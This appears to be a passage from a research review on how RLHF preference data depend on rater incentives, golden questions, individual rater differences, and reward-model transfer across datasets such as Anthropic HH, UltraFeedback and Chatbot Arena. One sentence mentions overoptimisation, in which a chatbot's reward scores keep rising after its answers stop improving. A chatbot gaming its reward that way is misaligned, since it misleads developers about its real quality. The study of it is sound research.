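| Numerical preference between two pieces of code | about 90 | 40 seconds | €0.16 |
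| Preference with a written rationale | 6 | 10 minutes | €2.50 |

Annotators can trace what a short program does in ten minutes, but often not in 40 seconds. If they use the extra time to read the code, correctness should affect their preferences more. However, they may spend most of that time writing.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe effort with a number θ between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, a rater judges properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a committed rater would choose answer A with probability p, the actual probability is

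θp + (1 − θ)/2

One way to model lazy raters is to multiply the preference rate's distance from 50% by a factor θ below 1, which shrinks the effect of every attribute by the same factor. Another is to multiply the difference between the answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry model by θ, which shrinks every attribute weight by that factor. Both versions imply that lazy raters make all the effects smaller without changing their order.

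Wu and Aji's planted-error experiment contradicts this. Their crowdworkers penalised major errors far less than the experts did, but showed no similar shortfall in penalising short answers. A realistic model would need a separate θ for each attribute, close to 1 for length and much lower for errors. Poor incentives would then make length more important relative to correctness.

Companies can't observe raters' effort directly, so some mix in golden questions, whose right answers they already know. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test based on n golden questions. The rater weighs the chance of a bonus against the work. If the rater's effort were fixed, the variance of the test result would fall exponentially as n grows. But a rater facing an accurate test can relax until they only just pass, so the variance falls only in proportion to 1/√(n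 log n). By this formula, going from 25 golden questions to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4.

They also tried golden questions, which are meant to detect careless annotators, on 90 people from Prolific. Some of the questions were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model's prediction was very certain. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed all the checks were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who failed at least one, and the gap was larger when the checks were ordinary-looking pairs. Those pairs were therefore better at detecting careless annotators, but the result doesn't show how careful annotators weigh length against correctness.

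Choosing golden questions with a reward model could introduce a bias toward long answers. If the model's confidence is highest when the better answer is also much longer, a company that keeps only the raters whose choices match the model's will tend to keep those who prefer long answers.

Excluding poor raters can also change the size of an effect without changing its sign. In an experiment with AI-generated images, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) excluded crowdworkers with a poor understanding of probability, who had given inconsistent estimates of their own preferences. The direction of every preference stayed the same, but the effects became larger.

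### Whether anyone has randomised incentives

Beck and colleagues did randomise pay. They offered half of their crowdworkers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, perhaps because it was too small. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay.

Task difficulty is another explanation. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules, and more money won't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Beck and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on whether performance pay helps. Their task also had right answers, which most comparisons of chatbots don't.

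None of these studies randomly varied pay, time or display and then measured how much length or correctness affected choices between chatbot answers. There may be no such study yet, although it wouldn't be hard to run. Each prompt would need a short and a long correct answer, and a short and a long answer with the same planted error. The longer versions should add words but no information. Some errors should be obvious and others subtle, to separate raters' carelessness from ignorance.

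Raters would first agree to take part, and only then would the researchers assign them at random to a condition. Otherwise, better pay might attract different people, and the experiment would mix up the effect of pay with the effect of recruitment. One group could earn a fixed amount per pair, another an hourly wage and a third a bonus for finding errors. Within each group, the researchers could also vary the minimum time per pair and whether the interface displays Markdown as formatted text. For two of the conditions, the regression would be

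log-odds of choosing A = (γ_L + δ_L T) ΔL + (γ_C + δ_C T) ΔC

ΔL and ΔC are the differences in length and correctness between the answers, and T is 1 in the new condition and 0 in the ordinary one. γ_L and γ_C are the weights in the ordinary condition, and δ_L and δ_C are how much the new condition changes them. Detecting a fall in the long answer's win rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 independent judgements per condition. At *AlpacaFarm*'s price, two conditions would cost less than $800, though the study would need more judgements if each rater supplied several.

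### How much individuals differ under one protocol

Averages can differ between datasets just because the raters are different people. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for differences among users of Chatbot Arena. They selected the 115 users with at least 25 votes from the 13,383 in its 2023 release and ranked the chatbots separately for each user. They calculated the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the overall one.

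The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, under which 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall leaderboard misleads most of these users.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Each user wrote 59 different prompts on average, and the dataset has about 20 chatbots, so each chatbot appears in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. Personal rankings would look very different from the overall one even if all the users had identical tastes. The Bradley–Terry model is especially unreliable with so few comparisons, because a chatbot that wins all of them gets an extremely high estimate. Splitting each user's votes into two random halves and comparing the resulting rankings would show how much of the divergence is noise.

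Some of the real divergence may also come from the prompts. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted personal Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of a user's prompts, with 35% less error than using the average ratings for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose their model's settings by its performance on the same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

Community Alignment gives better evidence of personal taste, because many annotators rated enough conversations to estimate individual weights. The weight of paragraphs over lists averages −0.37 per SD, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators. If another team hired 20 such people and each supplied an equal share of the data, the average weight would have a standard deviation of 0.42/√20 ≈ 0.09 and would usually fall between −0.55 and −0.19. Two teams could get effects that differ threefold in size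 just because they hired different people, though both would find that annotators prefer lists on average. With 3,000 raters, the range would shrink to about −0.39 to −0.35.

This matters for Anthropic HH, with its few dozen main raters, but much less for the large arenas, unless a few people cast most of the votes.

### The likeliest cause for each attribute

No single part of the protocol explains all the differences. The evidence points to different causes for different attributes.

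| Difference | Likeliest main cause | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the length effect | Response pool | The same lawyers showed a much smaller effect after the weaker answers became longer |
| Sign of the effect of code blocks | Prompts | The sign differs between coding and writing on one website |
| Sign of the effect of refusals | Prompts and instructions | Reward models fail when they move between the two halves of Anthropic HH |
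| Size of the correctness effect | Raters' effort and knowledge | Crowdworkers and experts reacted differently to the same planted errors |
| Sign of the effect of casual tone | Unknown | Arena's voters and PRISM's participants never judged the same pairs |

The legal study and the planted-error experiment provide the strongest evidence, because most other things stayed the same. The cause of the difference on refusals is less certain, because nobody has given the same harmful requests and answers to both Arena's voters and Anthropic's workers.

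### Predicting choices in another dataset

Unstable weights matter to developers if a reward model trained on one dataset poorly predicts the choices in another. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made an early comparison of Anthropic HH, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They tested the reward models trained on each dataset on new pairs from that dataset and on RewardBench, but not on the other datasets' choices.

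UltraFeedback was the best training data for chat, HH for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. A larger dataset didn't make up for using the wrong one. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH.

Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. Reversing 30% of the labels changes an answer's win rate from P to 0.3 + 0.4P. A 70% win rate becomes 58%, so the same answer still wins most of its comparisons. Raters who sometimes click at random therefore do limited harm to a reward model's accuracy, but raters who consistently overlook errors teach it the wrong weights for length, style and correctness.

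Random mistakes can still hurt a chatbot trained with the reward model. In simulations, *AlpacaFarm* found that these mistakes caused most of the overoptimisation, in which a chatbot's scores keep rising after its answers stop improving.

Newer studies test more directly whether reward models transfer between datasets. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models on HH, UltraFeedback and Skywork's collection of preference pairs, and tested each on all three. The model trained on a given dataset usually made the best predictions for it. Still, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback correctly predicted about two thirds of human choices in four other datasets.

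*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examined why some training data transfer better. It trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of HH, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit and UltraFeedback, then tested them on one set of UltraFeedback pairs. Large score gaps between answers helped, and so did connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the kinds of comparison in the test. This fits the distinction between measurable and expressed preferences. But another reward model labelled the test pairs, so the results measure agreement with that model's labels and are only indirect evidence about people's preferences.

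Covering many comparisons may not be enough if users want different things. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts with four answers in different styles, where the preferred style varied. The best model identified the right answer only 49.27% of the time.

### Mixing datasets and changing labels

Developers often train on several datasets at once, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences may cancel out or affect the chatbot in unexpected ways. For example, casual answers win 60% of relevant pairs in Arena and 35% in PRISM, so they would win 47.5% in a mixture with equal numbers of these pairs from each. A reward model with one weight for tone would learn almost no preference from that mixture, although both groups of raters have a preference about tone.

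A reward model that used only this weight would slightly favour the less casual answer. It would be right on 40% of Arena's pairs and 65% of PRISM's, an average of 52.5%. If it could infer from the prompt which preference applied, it would average 62.5%. The large reward models trained on both halves of HH did something similar for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model can't do this when the same prompt appears in both datasets and only the raters differ, unless its input also specifies whose preference to predict.

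Another option is to correct the labels that teach an unwanted preference. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's votes, it got only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model had learned to score refusals low, even when a chatbot should refuse the request.

The researchers then ranked the pairs by how strongly they contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs so that the refusal won. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The prompts and answers stayed the same, so the changed labels caused the improvement.

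The new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The method also replaces voters' choices with the researchers' view of what voters should have chosen. This is easy to defend when a chatbot declined a toxic request but harder when it refused a harmless one, and the refusal feature can include both. Anyone relabeling pairs for features further down the list would need to read the pairs first.

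Relabelling affects rankings too. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the reversed labels, the ratings of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.
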